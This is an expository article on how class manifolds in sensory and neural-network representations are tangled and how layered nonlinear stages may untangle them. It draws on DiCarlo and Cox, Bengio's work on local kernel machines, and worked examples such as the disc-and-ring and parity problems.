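# Tangled class structure in learned representations and how layered models untangle it

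## Classes that are smooth up close and intertwined overall

An eye, a camera or an artificial neural network turns each input into a list of numbers. All the lists for one class (every image of one face, say) form a set in a space with one dimension for each number. Close to any single example, the set is often smooth, so turning the face by a degree changes the numbers only a little. But the whole set can wind around the sets of other classes so that no simple boundary separates them. In neuroscience, *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) treats this tangling as the central problem of object recognition. In machine learning, *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives a closely related account of why it is hard for machines to learn from raw data. Both papers propose that a series of transformations could pull the classes apart.

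### Points, surfaces and flat boundaries

A representation is the list of numbers that stands for an input at one stage of processing, such as pixel values, the firing rates of neurons, or the activations in one layer of a network. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The eye sends its signals to the brain through about a million retinal ganglion cells, so DiCarlo and Cox treat one glimpse as a point in a space of about a million dimensions, ignoring timing and noise.

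As a face turns slowly from left to right, its point moves along a curve. If the face also nods, its possible points form a curved two-dimensional surface. Changes in position, distance and lighting add a few more dimensions, but the total is still very small compared with the million dimensions of the space. DiCarlo and Cox call this surface the object manifold. The corresponding set for a class broader than one object, such as "dogs", is a class manifold.

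To report whether the face is present, a brain or a machine has to divide the space into a "yes" region and a "no" region. A linear readout does this in the simplest way: it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In symbols, it answers yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D + b > 0,

where the x's are the D numbers of the representation, the w's are the weights, and b sets the threshold. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold puts all of one class on one side and all of the other on the other side. If two class manifolds share no point and there is still no such hyperplane, they are tangled.

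A sufficiently contorted boundary could separate the classes in the raw image, so a flat one isn't strictly necessary. DiCarlo and Cox concede that the choice between "complicated decision on the raw image" and "transformation, then simple decision" is largely a matter of terminology. They prefer the second description because it splits the problem into stages, as the visual system does, and because a single neuron could plausibly make the simple decision by summing its weighted inputs and firing if the sum exceeds a threshold.

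### A disc inside a ring

Let class A be all the points of a plane within distance 1 of the origin, and class B all the points at distances between 2 and 3. A is a disc and B is a ring around it, with an empty gap one unit wide between them. No line separates the two classes. The proof uses convexity, as Grosse's university course notes *Linear Classification* do for similar cases. Each side of a line is convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it also contains the segment between them. The points (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0) both belong to the ring, and their midpoint (0, 0) is the centre of the disc. So any line that has the entire ring on one side also has the centre of the disc on that side.

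Give each point a third coordinate, z = x² + y², its squared distance from the origin. The plane bends upwards into a bowl. The disc becomes the bottom of the bowl, with z between 0 and 1, and the ring becomes a band higher up, with z between 4 and 9. The flat plane z = 2.5 separates them. In the formula above, the weights are 0, 0 and 1, and b is −2.5. The course chapter *Linear Separability* includes a version of this problem as an exercise, and Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, use two concentric circles to argue that extra dimensions make separation easier.

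The new coordinate adds no information to x and y, but it makes the relevant quantity, distance from the centre, available to a weighted sum. Someone had to know that this distance mattered. Grosse says he pulled his own hand-picked features for another problem "out of a hat", and there is no general method for finding good ones.

The ring also shows exactly what "locally smooth, globally nonlinear" means. If the ring is thinned to a circle of radius 2.5, the vertical line x = 2.5 approximates it well near the point (2.5, 0). Ten degrees around the circle, the gap between them is only 0.04, but on the far side it is 5. A straight class boundary also works only locally. The line x = 1.2 correctly separates the disc from the ring near (2.5, 0), and y = 1.2 does so near (0, 2.5), but x = 1.2 leaves the whole left half of the ring on the disc's side. The four lines x = ±1.2 and y = ±1.2 form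 a box that contains the disc and doesn't touch the ring, so they separate the classes if a point counts as class A only when it passes all four tests. Adding the four tests into one weighted sum fails completely, because the left and right weights cancel, as do the up and down weights.

Bengio and colleagues describe curved data in the same terms. The tangent plane is the flat patch that best fits a surface at a given point. It is the same everywhere on a flat surface but changes from place to place on a curved one, so some methods model a curved surface as a patchwork of flat pieces. Four pieces are enough for a disc in a plane. With many interacting factors, the number of wrinkles to cover may grow exponentially, which is why learning from neighbouring examples requires so much data.

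### Two faces, crumpled together

Raw images have the same problem as the ring. In *Do rats see like we see?*, Rust (2017) notes that one object can produce very different pixel patterns as distance, angle and light change, while different objects can produce similar patterns.

Grosse also gives a proof for a small case. The images have 16 pixels, and there are two different patterns, each with 4 pixels switched on. Each pattern can slide to any of 16 positions, wrapping around at the edges. For either pattern, averaging all 16 versions gives 0.25 at every pixel. A linear readout that accepts every version of the first pattern must also accept their average, but to reject every version of the second it would have to reject that same average. No set of weights can do both, so sliding alone is enough to tangle the two patterns.

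DiCarlo and Cox gave a more realistic demonstration using models of two faces. They generated images of 120 by 120 pixels, so each image was a point in 14,400 dimensions. The faces varied mildly in pose, position, scale and lighting. DiCarlo and Cox plotted only the part of each face's surface that came from changes in pose, using the three axes that best showed identity, left–right pose and up–down pose. Even in this favourable view, the two surfaces wound through each other. They appear to cross in the plot but do not cross in the full space. DiCarlo and Cox compare them to two sheets of paper crumpled together, where every spot belongs to one sheet or the other but no flat cut can separate the sheets. They conclude that the information needed for everyday recognition is usually present but "badly formatted".

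As evidence, the plot is weaker than the 16-pixel proof. Showing only three axes out of 14,400 can hide a separating hyperplane, and DiCarlo and Cox give an example in which five flat manifolds in seven dimensions look mixed up from one angle and separate cleanly from another. Picking the axes that best separate identity partly addresses this problem, but the demonstration reports no error rate for a linear readout. *Linear Separability* also sets out a 1965 theorem by Cover, which implies that a hyperplane can split any D + 1 points in D dimensions in every possible way, as long as the points avoid special alignments. A hyperplane could therefore sort up to 14,401 such images correctly into Joe and Sam, or sort them just as perfectly under random labels. So a readout that sorts a finite batch of pictures proves little unless it also works on views that were not used to fit it.

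The difference between having information and having it in a usable format also applies to single neurons. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai, De Franceschi and colleagues (2017) computed how much information a neuron's responses carried about an object's identity across different views, and how much of that information a linear decoder could extract. The first quantity is an upper bound on what simple decoders can extract. Two neurons can carry similar amounts of information and still differ in how linearly separable they make the objects.

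Class manifolds can also truly overlap. Under heavy occlusion, or when an object points almost straight at the viewer, two different objects can produce the same image, so their manifolds touch. DiCarlo and Cox regard such cases as fundamentally ambiguous and resolvable only by prior assumptions about what is likely. If the disc in the earlier example had radius 2.5 instead of 1, the point (2.2, 0) would belong to both classes, with a squared radius of 4.84 in either case. No added coordinate can help, because any transformation sends identical inputs to identical outputs. DiCarlo and Cox treat ordinary background clutter as another source of variation, which bends and tangles the manifolds without making them meet.

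### Bengio's account: factors behind the data

Bengio and colleagues started from a different question, namely what makes one representation better than another. Their answer rests on a list of priors, which are assumptions about the world general enough to help with many learning tasks:

- Smoothness: similar inputs generally call for similar outputs.
- Multiple explanatory factors: several underlying causes generate the data, and most of what a learner finds out about one holds across many settings of the others.
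- A hierarchy of factors: abstract concepts build on less abstract ones.
- Semi-supervised learning: some of the factors that explain the inputs also explain the labels, so unlabelled data help.
- Shared factors across tasks.
- Manifolds: the data concentrate near regions with far fewer dimensions than the space they sit in.
- Natural clustering: different classes lie on separate manifolds.
- Temporal and spatial coherence: successive or neighbouring observations tend to share a category, or to differ by a small move along the manifold.
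- Sparsity: only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input.
- Simple dependencies: in a good high-level representation the factors relate to each other in simple, typically linear, ways.

The manifold assumption allows data points to sit slightly off the surface, and there may be several disconnected surfaces with different numbers of dimensions. Under the natural clustering assumption, small moves along a manifold also tend to preserve the class, and a straight path between examples of different classes generally crosses a region where data are rare. The disc and the ring satisfy this because every path between them crosses the gap. They are still tangled, so separate manifolds do not guarantee that a flat boundary can separate the classes. Even a straight path between two points in the ring, which belong to the same class, can cross the gap and pass through the disc.

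DiCarlo and Cox describe the problem as badly formatted information, while Bengio and colleagues describe it as entangled factors. Light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces all affect the same pixels in an image. The border of a shadow, for example, can look like the edge of an object. Bengio and colleagues expected a good representation to unfold complicated manifolds into simpler ones, and Bengio's group also tested this in experiments from 2012 on.

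### Untangling, disentangling and collapse

Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, aims for more than separating classes. He says that a representation disentangles the underlying factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, can predict them, ideally from only a few of its elements. Untangling requires only that a hyperplane can separate the classes. Collapse shrinks each class manifold towards a single point, which separates the classes by discarding the variation within them.

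The disc and the ring can illustrate all three. Adding the squared radius as a third coordinate untangles the classes but does not disentangle the data, because a point's direction from the centre is still spread over x and y, and no weighted sum recovers it. It does not flatten the data either, since the flat disc becomes a curved cap. Describing each point by its distance and direction from the centre disentangles the data, because each factor has its own number. It also lets a threshold of 1.5 on the distance separate the classes. Replacing every disc point with 0 and every ring point with 1 is collapse, which makes the class as easy to read as possible but permanently discards the direction.

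The literature often doesn't distinguish disentangling from untangling. Li and Wang give "disentanglement" as another name for manifold untangling. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "disentangle" and "untangle" interchangeably for making classes easier to separate. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) takes collapse as its objective and calls a map that separates the classes a "data disentangler". A paper that claims disentangling may therefore have shown only that a hyperplane can separate the classes, and nothing about pose or lighting.

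The distinction matters when the same features are needed for a second task. Features that ignore pose can be used to identify a face but not to tell which way it is looking. Bengio and colleagues argue that because we rarely know in advance which factors will matter, the safest approach is to disentangle as many as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

DiCarlo and Cox reached a similar view by simulating inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last in the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. In one version, the textbook ideal, every neuron responded only to a face's identity, and each face's manifold collapsed to a point. In the other, 500 neurons preferred one face or the other to varying degrees and tolerated only limited changes in pose, position and size. The faces were still separable, but their manifolds were flattened rather than collapsed,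 and pose could still be read from the same population. The simulation shows that a population can separate objects without any single neuron being invariant. DiCarlo and Cox had to assign the responses by hand, because nobody at the time knew how to compute them from real images, so the simulation does not explain how a brain or a network could produce them from pixels.

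## Proofs that learning from nearby examples alone is costly

A learner can trace the boundary between classes without untangling them if it has enough examples close to every part of that boundary. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, worked out how many examples this can take for local learners, methods whose prediction at a point depends mostly on the training examples near it. Much of the work in machine learning at the time used such methods. They repeated the main proofs in a shorter paper, *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*.

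### Kernel machines and the curse of dimensionality

A kernel machine compares a new input x with each of its n training examples and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

The kernel K scores how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights α and the constant b, and the sign of f(x) gives the class. The best-known classifier of this kind is the support vector machine (SVM). A common choice of K is the Gaussian kernel,

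K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / σ²),

which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 once they are much further apart than the width σ. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe such a machine as a layer of template matchers, with the training examples as the templates.

This machine can easily separate the disc from the ring, although no line can. A single Gaussian at the centre of the disc, minus a suitable constant, is positive within a radius of 1.5 and negative beyond it. So tangling alone doesn't make a problem hard for a local learner.

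The number of dimensions can. For a wide class of methods that average over nearby examples, the expected error in d dimensions is

C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the noise from averaging too few examples, and the second is the blur from averaging over too wide a neighbourhood. The best compromise sets σ proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)). To match what n₁ examples achieve in one dimension, the learner needs about n₁^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions. For d = 16 the exponent is 4, so what takes 100 examples in one dimension takes about 100⁴, or 100 million, in sixteen.

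The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality in 1961. Suppose data fill a cube evenly, and a smaller cube inside it holds 1% of them. In one dimension, the smaller cube is 1% as long as the large one, but in sixteen dimensions its sides are 75% as long, so the "nearby" examples are spread across most of the range in every dimension.

Although images have thousands of pixels, the d that matters is the dimension of the manifold on which the data lie. For a face that only turns and nods, d is 2. A nearest-neighbour method uses only distances between close points, and on a smooth manifold those are almost the same as distances along the surface. Hamm and Steinwart (2020), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, proved a corresponding result for SVMs with Gaussian kernels.

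### Counting how often the boundary turns

Bengio and colleagues argued that even the manifold's dimension matters less than how often the answer changes across the manifold. Schmitt proved in *Descartes' Rule of Signs for Radial Basis Function Neural Networks* (2002) that, on a line, a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width, plus a constant, has at most 2k zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Bengio and colleagues' first result builds on this theorem.

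The bound follows from counting the zeros of the slope of f. Differentiating f removes the constant b, and dividing out a common factor that is never zero leaves a sum of k exponentials, each multiplied by a linear function of position. Such a sum has at most 2k − 1 zeros. The slope must be zero somewhere between any two consecutive zeros of f, so f has at most 2k zeros.

The same limit applies along any straight line in a space of any dimension. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from a Gaussian's centre to a point on the line is the sum of a fixed part, perpendicular to the line, and a part along it. Each Gaussian therefore reduces to a scaled one-dimensional Gaussian of the same width on the line. If some line crosses the class boundary 40 times, the machine needs at least 20 terms, and so at least 20 training examples.

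This theorem concerns boundaries that a line crosses many times, but a simpler boundary may be good enough. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a line crosses a wavy boundary 19 times, so producing that boundary requires at least 10 Gaussians. If most of the data lie far from the waves, a straight boundary, which two Gaussians can produce, may classify nearly all of them correctly.

### Parity

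The d-bit parity function returns +1 if a list of d zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. The possible inputs are the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so all of a corner's nearest neighbours belong to the opposite class. Bengio and colleagues proved that a kernel machine that places Gaussians of equal width on the corners needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to classify every corner correctly, which is 524,288 for d = 20.

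The proof first leaves out the constant b and shows that every corner needs a weight with the same sign as its label. It works by induction, with the one-bit case easy to check:

1. Split the cube into two halves according to the last bit. At any corner of one half, a Gaussian from the other half has the same effect as one on the matching corner of this half, reduced by a factor γ between 0 and 1.
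2. Take two matching corners, an even one with weight α and an odd one with weight α′. Each half is a parity problem with one bit fewer. If the claim holds for those smaller problems, α + γα′ must be positive and α′ + γα negative.
3. Both conditions can hold only if α is positive and α′ is negative, which proves the claim for the full cube.

Putting b back halves the number of Gaussians required. Equal Gaussians on all the corners add up to the same total at every corner, so b has the same effect there as adding a fixed amount to every weight. If fewer than half the corners carry a Gaussian, at least one even corner and one odd corner have weight zero. Their weights are still equal after the shift, but by the claim they must have opposite signs, so fewer than half cannot work. Exactly half is enough, with positive weights on the even corners and a negative b.

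Bengio and colleagues trained an SVM on 4,000 of the 32,768 corners for 15-bit parity. It got 90% of 20,000 new corners wrong, far worse than guessing. Slightly under 90% of the test corners were one bit flip away from a training example, and the SVM largely copied the label of the nearest example, which in those cases was wrong.

The bound doesn't apply if the Gaussians can be centred anywhere. Bengio and colleagues placed d + 1 of them at equal intervals on the diagonal from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner, with alternating signs and a small width. Each corner projects onto the centre for its number of ones, and that centre's sign gives the correct parity. Twenty-one Gaussians therefore solve 20-bit parity. Fewer are needed because projecting onto the diagonal changes the representation, reducing twenty bits to a single number, the count of ones. Training would not necessarily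 find this solution, and gradient descent has trouble learning parity.

### Unlabelled data and flat patches

Unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect, so a learner might use them to learn the shape of each class and then need only a few labels. Label propagation does this by linking each example to its neighbours in a graph and giving every example a value. It chooses values that agree with the known labels, differ little between linked examples, and stay small. The sign of an example's value gives its predicted class.

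Bengio and colleagues proved that the result has no more regions of constant label than there are labelled examples. Suppose a positive region contained no labelled example. All its linked neighbours outside the region would have values of zero or below. Setting every value in the region to zero would reduce the differences across its border, remove those inside it and leave the known labels unchanged, so the original values were not optimal.

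For the disc and the ring, one label in each can be enough, since the gap keeps their graphs apart. A checkerboard of 64 squares needs about 64 labels, although its pattern is easy to describe. The theorem is informative for graphs that link only near neighbours. Bengio and colleagues conjectured but did not prove a similar limit for graphs that link every pair of points with a weight that decreases with distance.

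Methods that learn the shape of a manifold from neighbouring points face a related problem. At each point, they can model the surface only along combinations of the directions to nearby examples. On a 100-dimensional manifold, five influential neighbours can supply at most 5 of the 100 directions. Approximating a d-dimensional manifold with flat pieces requires at least d + 1 examples per piece, and the number of pieces of radius r needed to cover a region of radius R grows roughly as (R/r)^d. Even if each piece is half as wide as the region, covering it takes about 33,000 pieces for d = 15 and 34 billion for d = 35.

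Image manifolds can curve so sharply that covering them takes much smaller pieces. Bengio and LeCun point out that sliding a high-contrast image by one pixel rotates its tangent plane by almost 90 degrees. As a W slides across the frame, a pixel in the lower half changes from white to black and back four times. Images of different letters also come close together, since a U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a slightly shifted U.

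Using a wider kernel doesn't remove the problem. When σ is much larger than the spread of the data, the boundary of a Gaussian SVM becomes nearly flat, so it can no longer follow a winding path. Bengio and colleagues conjectured that any method with this combination of locality and smoothness needs examples in proportion to the number of smooth pieces. They argued for this general claim but did not prove it.

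Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, proved a more precise link between curvature and the difficulty of learning for a different family of models, which map the input to k features through a linear map plus a nonlinear correction, then apply a smooth function to the features. The bound on their complexity includes a term that depends on the full input dimension d and shrinks as the correction gets smaller. For data in a thin tube around a curved manifold, where the answer depends only on the nearest point of the manifold, the correction needed is at most proportional to the curvature at the chosen scale. In a test case with data around a circle, such models cannot get below a certain error unless the allowed correction grows with the curvature. A model that assumes a circle from the start learns at the one-dimensional rate, so the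 effect of curvature in this case depends on whether the model already has the right kind of shape.

### How much real classes vary

The theorems guarantee a need for many training examples only when classes vary a great deal, so their practical importance depends on real data. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured how error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. They used two image datasets, each with a two-way classification task. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the task was to tell odd from even. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was to tell one group of five classes from the other five. The error fell roughly as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10, both with Gaussian kernels and with Laplace kernels, which fall off with distance instead of its square.

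If we know only that the target function changes at a limited rate, the best guarantee is that error falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input values per image, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Measured error falls far faster. Spigler and colleagues attribute this to the data's small effective dimension, about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, which they estimated from how fast the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as examples are added. At the measured rates, halving the error still takes about 6 times as much data on MNIST and about 1,000 times as much on CIFAR-10.

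Bengio and LeCun found a similar contrast between SVMs and convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors across the whole image. They used MNIST and NORB, a set of photographs of toys taken from many angles and under several lighting conditions. The toys in the NORB test set were absent from training. A harder version of NORB also shifts, rotates and rescales the toys and adds clutter. The table gives error rates.

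| Test | Gaussian SVM on pixels | Convolutional network | Gaussian SVM on the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 0.7% | – |
| NORB, plain background | 11.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| NORB, shifted and cluttered | 43.3% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

MNIST suits templates because its digits are centred and similar in size, and there the SVM slightly beat an ordinary network with one hidden layer, which had an error of 1.6%. In cluttered NORB images, most pixels belong to the background, so distances between whole images are a poor guide to the toy. The same kind of kernel machine that failed on pixels did better than the network when given the network's features (last column), so the main obstacle was the pixel representation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning or depth, though, because the convolutional design already builds in knowledge about shifted images.

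Later kernels with similar built-in knowledge closed much of the gap. In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (2014), a Gaussian kernel did slightly better than a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, but the paper acknowledges that convolutional networks can do much better than either. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) reports 90% accuracy for a fixed kernel built from small image patches and pooling, compared with 93% for the matching network. Adlam, Lee and colleagues reached 91.2% in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) after enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies. Kernel machines that learn their representation reached 94.5% in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024), which is still below the best networks.

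Kernel methods can perform best outside vision. *xRFM* (Belkin, 2025) reports the best results of 32 methods across 100 tabular regression data sets. Its method learns which features matter and combines kernels with a decision tree, so its results support kernel methods in general more than fixed templates.

### Whether locality is to blame

"Local" has two meanings here. A detector that looks at a 5-by-5 patch is local in the image, but it ignores all the other pixels, so it responds the same way across a huge region of the input space. A Gaussian template covers the whole image but responds only in a small region of that space. Suppose two small shapes can each appear independently in 1,000 positions. By Bengio and LeCun's count, whole-image templates must cover a million combinations, while patch detectors need only 2,000 placements. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional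 teacher-student scenarios* (2021) supports this with experiments. Kernels built on small patches avoided the curse on artificial tasks made of such patches, but the curse returned when the patch grew to the size of the input. Error also fell faster with smaller patches on CIFAR-10.

*How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) traces the limit to rotational symmetry rather than locality. A Gaussian kernel gives the same score if both inputs rotate together, so it treats all directions alike. When the effective dimension grows as a power of the number of examples, kernels with this symmetry can reliably learn only polynomials of low degree. This holds for both wide and narrow kernels, so making a kernel less local doesn't remove the limit. Parity on d bits is an extreme case because it is a product of d factors, one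 for each bit, and so a polynomial of degree d.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to real images in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They split the target into polynomials. A polynomial generally takes more examples to learn if it has a high degree or uses directions in which the data vary little. From this decomposition and the covariance of the data, they predicted kernel learning curves on several image sets. Fully connected networks that changed their features during training learned the polynomials in the same order, so learning features does not by itself remove the preference for simple polynomials.

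Zakai and Ritov, in *How Local Should a Learning Method Be?*, proved that any method that converges to the right answer on every possible distribution must, in the limit, depend mainly on nearby examples. Nearest-neighbour methods are local in a stricter sense, because they ignore distant examples, and the paper shows in a one-dimensional setting that every reasonable method of this strict kind has a better alternative. The theorem concerns unlimited data, so it is compatible with the 2005 proofs about finite data, but it does mean that locality in itself can't be the flaw.

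### Functions that vary a lot but are simple to describe

Bengio and colleagues argue that a highly variable function can be learned without detailed knowledge of the task. A program for parity needs only to keep one bit and flip it whenever it reads a one, so it is just as short for a million bits as for ten. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity. A learner that preferred short programs could pick out parity or a sine wave from few examples, however often the output changes. Bengio and colleagues did not propose searching through programs. They used this thought experiment to show that a general preference other than smoothness can make such functions learnable.

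Bengio and LeCun looked for that preference in the architecture of the learner. They divided shallow architectures into those with fixed features, those with templates taken from the training examples, and those with one layer of simple trainable features. The 21-Gaussian solution to parity belongs to the last group, so a learner can avoid the template bound without being deep. They still argued that shallow circuits can need exponentially more components than deep ones, and favoured networks with many trainable layers. They assumed that the functions behind perception are built from simpler functions, so that a network could learn the simple ones first and reuse them in higher layers.

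## How a stack of layers is supposed to separate the classes

A learner can change the representation until a simple boundary separates the classes, instead of using more and more examples to trace a winding one. Most proposals for doing this with layers combine detecting a particular arrangement of features with ignoring exactly where it occurs. Readers can check both operations by hand in an example with eight pixels.

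### A ring of eight pixels

In a simple example, each image has eight pixels arranged in a ring, so pixel 8 is next to pixel 1. A class A image has two adjacent pixels on (value 1) and the rest off (value 0). A class B image also has two pixels on, but with one off pixel between them. Each pattern can start at any of the eight positions.

Each pixel is on in two of the eight images in each class, so both classes have the same average image, with a value of 0.25 at every pixel. Therefore, no linear readout can separate them, as in Grosse's 16-pixel proof.

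Now add a layer of eight units, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels:

h_i = max(0, x_i + x_(i+1) − 1).

The rectifier, max(0, u), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each unit therefore outputs 1 if both its pixels are on, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of the eight units outputs 1 for an A image and none does for a B image, so a threshold of 0.5 on the sum of their outputs separates the classes.

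Without the rectifier, the eight values x_i + x_(i+1) − 1 add up to −4 for every image in both classes. The order of the steps also matters, because adding up the pixels first gives 2 for both classes, and no later step can recover the difference.

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) proves a more general result about classes with the same mean. If z has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the average of max(0, z) is its standard deviation divided by √(2π). Rectifying therefore turns a difference in spread into a difference in mean, which a linear readout can use. The ring is similar, since x_i + x_(i+1) averages 0.5 in both classes but has a variance of 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. The proof pairs each unit with another of opposite sign. Since max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, a weighted sum can recover the original input, so this layer can't make the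 best linear readout worse. On CIFAR-10, one trained layer using absolute values cut a linear classifier's error from 60.5% to 28.1%.

The eight units still show where an A pattern starts, but every B image gives eight zeros, so all B images map to the same point. Eight more units, g_i = max(0, x_i + x_(i+2) − 1), fix this by detecting pairs with a gap. The sum of the h's still gives the class, and h_i + g_i equals 1 only if the pattern starts at pixel i. The sixteen numbers untangle the classes and keep the position, which is discarded only in the final sum.

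### Alternating selectivity and tolerance

In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) describe the two operations as AND-like and OR-like. An AND-like unit needs a combination of inputs to respond, which makes it selective. An OR-like unit responds if any of several similar inputs is active, which makes it tolerant of changes such as a shift in position.

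The idea of combining inputs in AND-like and OR-like stages goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described two kinds of neuron in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In their model, a simple cell combines inputs in an AND-like way, so it responds to one orientation at one place. A complex cell combines simple cells with the same preferred orientation in an OR-like way, so it tolerates small shifts. Kunihiko Fukushima stacked several such pairs of stages in his neocognitron of 1980. Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio did the same in HMAX (1999), where the OR-like units output the maximum of their inputs. *Simple and complex cells revisited* (Li and Wang, 2023) places convolutional networks in the same line of models.

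One AND stage and one OR stage may not be enough to separate the classes. Suppose each image is a ring of 16 pixels containing two pairs of adjacent active pixels. In class C the second pair starts four pixels after the first, and in class D it starts six pixels after. Pooling all the pair detectors gives 2 for both classes. A second layer of AND-like units, max(0, h_i + h_(i+4) − 1), responds to C and not to D. To tolerate small changes in spacing, an OR stage can go between the two AND stages, with each unit taking the maximum of two neighbouring detectors. Because this pooling is local, it preserves enough of the arrangement for the second AND stage to accept spacings of three, four or five pixels and still reject six.

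In this example, the right detectors were already chosen. Choosing them for real images is much harder, and DiCarlo and colleagues report mixed results for the models available in 2012. One model of this family did about as well as people when each image appeared for only 20 milliseconds, followed by a masking image, but much worse than people at 200 milliseconds. On some tests, such models did only slightly better than a simple imitation of V1. Their pattern of confusions between objects also differed from that of neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo and his collaborators had also built thousands of variants that learned from video without labels, then selected the best with recognition tests. The selected models beat the leading computer-vision systems of the time. So alternating the two operations can work, but the general recipe doesn't specify most of the important choices.

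Li and Wang object that pooling makes these models narrower at each stage, whereas they say the number of neurons grows from V1 to IT. They propose using many pooling layers in parallel to widen the representation. DiCarlo and colleagues, however, place the large expansion at the entrance to V1, where the number of output neurons rises about thirtyfold, and assume that each local circuit after that has roughly equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

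### Flattening in small steps

Pooling taken to its limit collapses each object manifold. DiCarlo and Cox wanted to flatten the manifolds instead, and suggested that no stage has to do this for a whole object at once. A V1 neuron receives signals from only a small part of the image, but a group of such neurons could flatten the variation within that part. V2 could then do the same with V1's output, and so on up to IT, with each stage taking about 20 milliseconds.

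They claimed that "flattening at local, small scales can ultimately produce flattening at a global scale". The timing is consistent with a series of quick steps, but they did not prove that locally flattened pieces form a flat whole, and a crumpled sheet can keep its large folds after every small patch is smoothed.

Bécigneul (2017), in *On the effect of pooling on the geometry of representations*, offers partial mathematical support. He studied what happens when a layer replaces an image with its average over a range of transformations, such as all shifts within a square window. If the window is *a* pixels wide, shifting the image by a small amount ε both horizontally and vertically changes the average by at most about 4ε/*a* times the length of the image's vector of pixel values. For a one-pixel shift and a 20-pixel window, that is a fifth of the vector's length. When the transformations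 include both shifts and rotations, he also found an upper limit on the curvature of the resulting surface, and this limit falls as 1/*a*².

These theorems cover transformations of a flat image, such as shifts, rotations and shears, but not clutter or a head turning in depth. The curvature result also assumes that averaging never makes two transformed versions of an image identical. It bounds intrinsic curvature, the kind that someone could measure without leaving the surface. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has no intrinsic curvature, and neither does the surface that an image traces out when it only shifts, however much that surface winds through pixel space.

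Averaging is also linear, so it cannot untangle classes by itself. If a weighted sum of the averaged pixels could separate two classes, some weighted sum of the original pixels could too. In the eight-pixel ring, averaging over all positions turns every A and every B into the same grey image. Pooling helps separate classes only when a non-linear step comes before it.

### Expansion, tuning and time

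DiCarlo and Cox suggested three ideas, all consistent with known physiology, that might together allow the brain to flatten manifolds. They did not test the ideas together in a working model.

The simplest way to separate the classes is expansion. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells, so it represents the same image in a much larger space. If each image activates only a few of these neurons, it occupies a small part of that space, which makes it easier to find directions in which the manifolds are flat and separate. The ring example is a small case of expansion, from eight pixels to sixteen detectors.

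In their earlier paper, Li and Wang argue that the extra dimensions matter more than the non-linearity. They cite Whitney's 1936 theorem that any smooth manifold of dimension m fits into a space of 2m + 1 dimensions without crossing itself, and later results on untying knots in high-dimensional spaces. These theorems guarantee that a space with enough dimensions has room for the manifolds, but they do not provide a map from pixels that separates them. Li and Wang's examples also rely on non-linear coordinates. For the exclusive-or problem, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, they add the answer itself as a third coordinate. Extra coordinates that are only weighted sums of the old ones would not help.

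DiCarlo and colleagues add that the weights of an expansion may not need much learning. Model layers with random weights already tend to make objects easier to read out, largely because of divisive normalisation, which divides each unit's output by the activity of a pool of its neighbours. This step is non-linear and bends the space, because each unit's output now depends on the activity of the rest of the pool.

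Tuning means concentrating neurons on the patterns that natural images contain. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like random noise and never occur in daily life. If few neurons respond to those arrangements, more are available to spread out the images that do occur. This also gives the system a built-in bias, because it will represent familiar combinations of features better than strange ones.

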